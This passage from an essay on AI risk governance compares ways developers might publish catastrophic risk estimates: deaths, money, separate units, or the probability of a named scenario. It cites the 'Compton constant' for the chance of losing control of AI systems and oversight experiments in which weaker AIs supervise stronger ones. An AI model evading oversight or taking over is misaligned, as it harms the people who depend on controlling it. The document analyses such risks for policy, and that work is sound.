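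Yet people do accept trade-offs between safety and money in their own purchases. Viscusi cites an example from Stephen Breyer, a former US Supreme Court justice, of a rule that would cost $100 billion and save ten lives a year for forty years, or $250 million per life. Breyer calculated that a country willing to spend at this rate should also be willing to pay $48,077 extra per car to cut the risk of dying in it by 5%. Few drivers would pay that. The comparison with a car lets people understand the cost without having to say what a life is worth. A report could do the same for an AI safeguard by giving its cost per household beside the cut in each person's risk.

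A low risk estimate doesn't necessarily reassure people. Viscusi describes studies in which consumers would pay far more to eliminate a product risk of 5 in 10,000 than to get a larger reduction that left some risk. If people judge AI in the same way, any honest estimate will look bad beside a competitor's promise that its product is "safe".

### Four ways to report the estimate

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that developers should publish numerical estimates of total risk before and after safeguards, including risk from dangers that nobody has identified. They respond to the objection that critics would attack the numbers by saying that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing them. They also want developers to halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits, which requires measuring both in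 comparable units.

The invented developer B from the previous section could report its yearly risk in several ways:

| Form of report | What B would publish for a year |
|---|---|
| One figure in deaths | 1,000 expected deaths |
| One figure in money, with the rate | $16 billion, at $14 million per death |
| Several units side by side | 1,000 expected deaths; $2 billion of economic damage |
| Probability of a named scenario | 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent disempowerment |

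A single figure in deaths works best for a regulator with a fixed limit. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. With a limit in deaths, the regulator doesn't have to argue over the value of a statistical life (VSL), and developers can't meet the limit by moving the danger to poorer countries. The main drawback is that the figure leaves out theft, contaminated land and disempowerment that kills no one. A developer could publish a reassuring number even if its models caused an accident like Fukushima every year.

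Money is more useful for decisions about spending. A developer can compare $16 billion of harm directly with the price of a safeguard, and a court or government can base a fine on it. But publishing the rate per death doesn't show how much of the total comes from deaths. "$16 billion, at $14 million per death" could mean no deaths, or more than 1,100 deaths and no economic damage. To show the split, B would also have to publish the number of deaths or a second total at another rate. Even then, B's document would contain a price per life, which the mock jurors punished most heavily.

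The UK's National Risk Register scores deaths and economic damage separately instead of combining them into a single total. Touzet and colleagues describe how it places very different threats, from pandemics to cyberattacks, on a chart of likelihood against impact. Readers can see that a danger is severe in either respect without converting one into the other, but those who must choose between a deadly danger and an expensive one have to decide for themselves how to weigh deaths against money. The broad scores also hide differences among the worst outcomes. The highest category starts at 1,000 deaths, so 2,000 deaths and human extinction get the same score. AI catastrophe estimates could avoid this by giving the actual numbers for deaths and economic damage side by side.

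In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer to limit probability times severity, with severity measured, for example, in casualties for biological risks and economic damage for cyber risks. Where severity is hard to quantify, they allow a developer or regulator to describe a scenario and limit only its probability, without a unit of harm. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

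Aviation already limits how often a defined event may happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration defines a catastrophic failure as one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, and allows less than one per billion flight-hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. The number of passengers on board isn't part of the rule. The rule works partly because everybody knows what a crash is, and because the number of people who can die in one is fairly limited.

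The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of their systems. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton accepted the first nuclear test in 1945 because the calculated odds that it would ignite the atmosphere were at most a few in a million. Like any separate probability of disempowerment, the Compton constant has the advantage that nobody has to convert it into deaths. But while Compton's colleagues could use known physics, Tegmark and his co-authors had to infer how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones from experiments with games, which are much weaker evidence about a real takeover.

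A bare probability also depends on how the scenario is described. "Damage to critical infrastructure" could mean an hour without power in one town or a week without power for 100 million people, and a 5% chance of the first is much better than a 1% chance of the second. A developer could divide a danger into smaller scenarios that each stay under a regulator's probability limit. Five independent kinds of attack with an 8% chance each would all pass a 10% limit, but the chance of at least one is 34%. The regulator would need to fix the list of scenarios in advance and also limit the chance that any of them happens.
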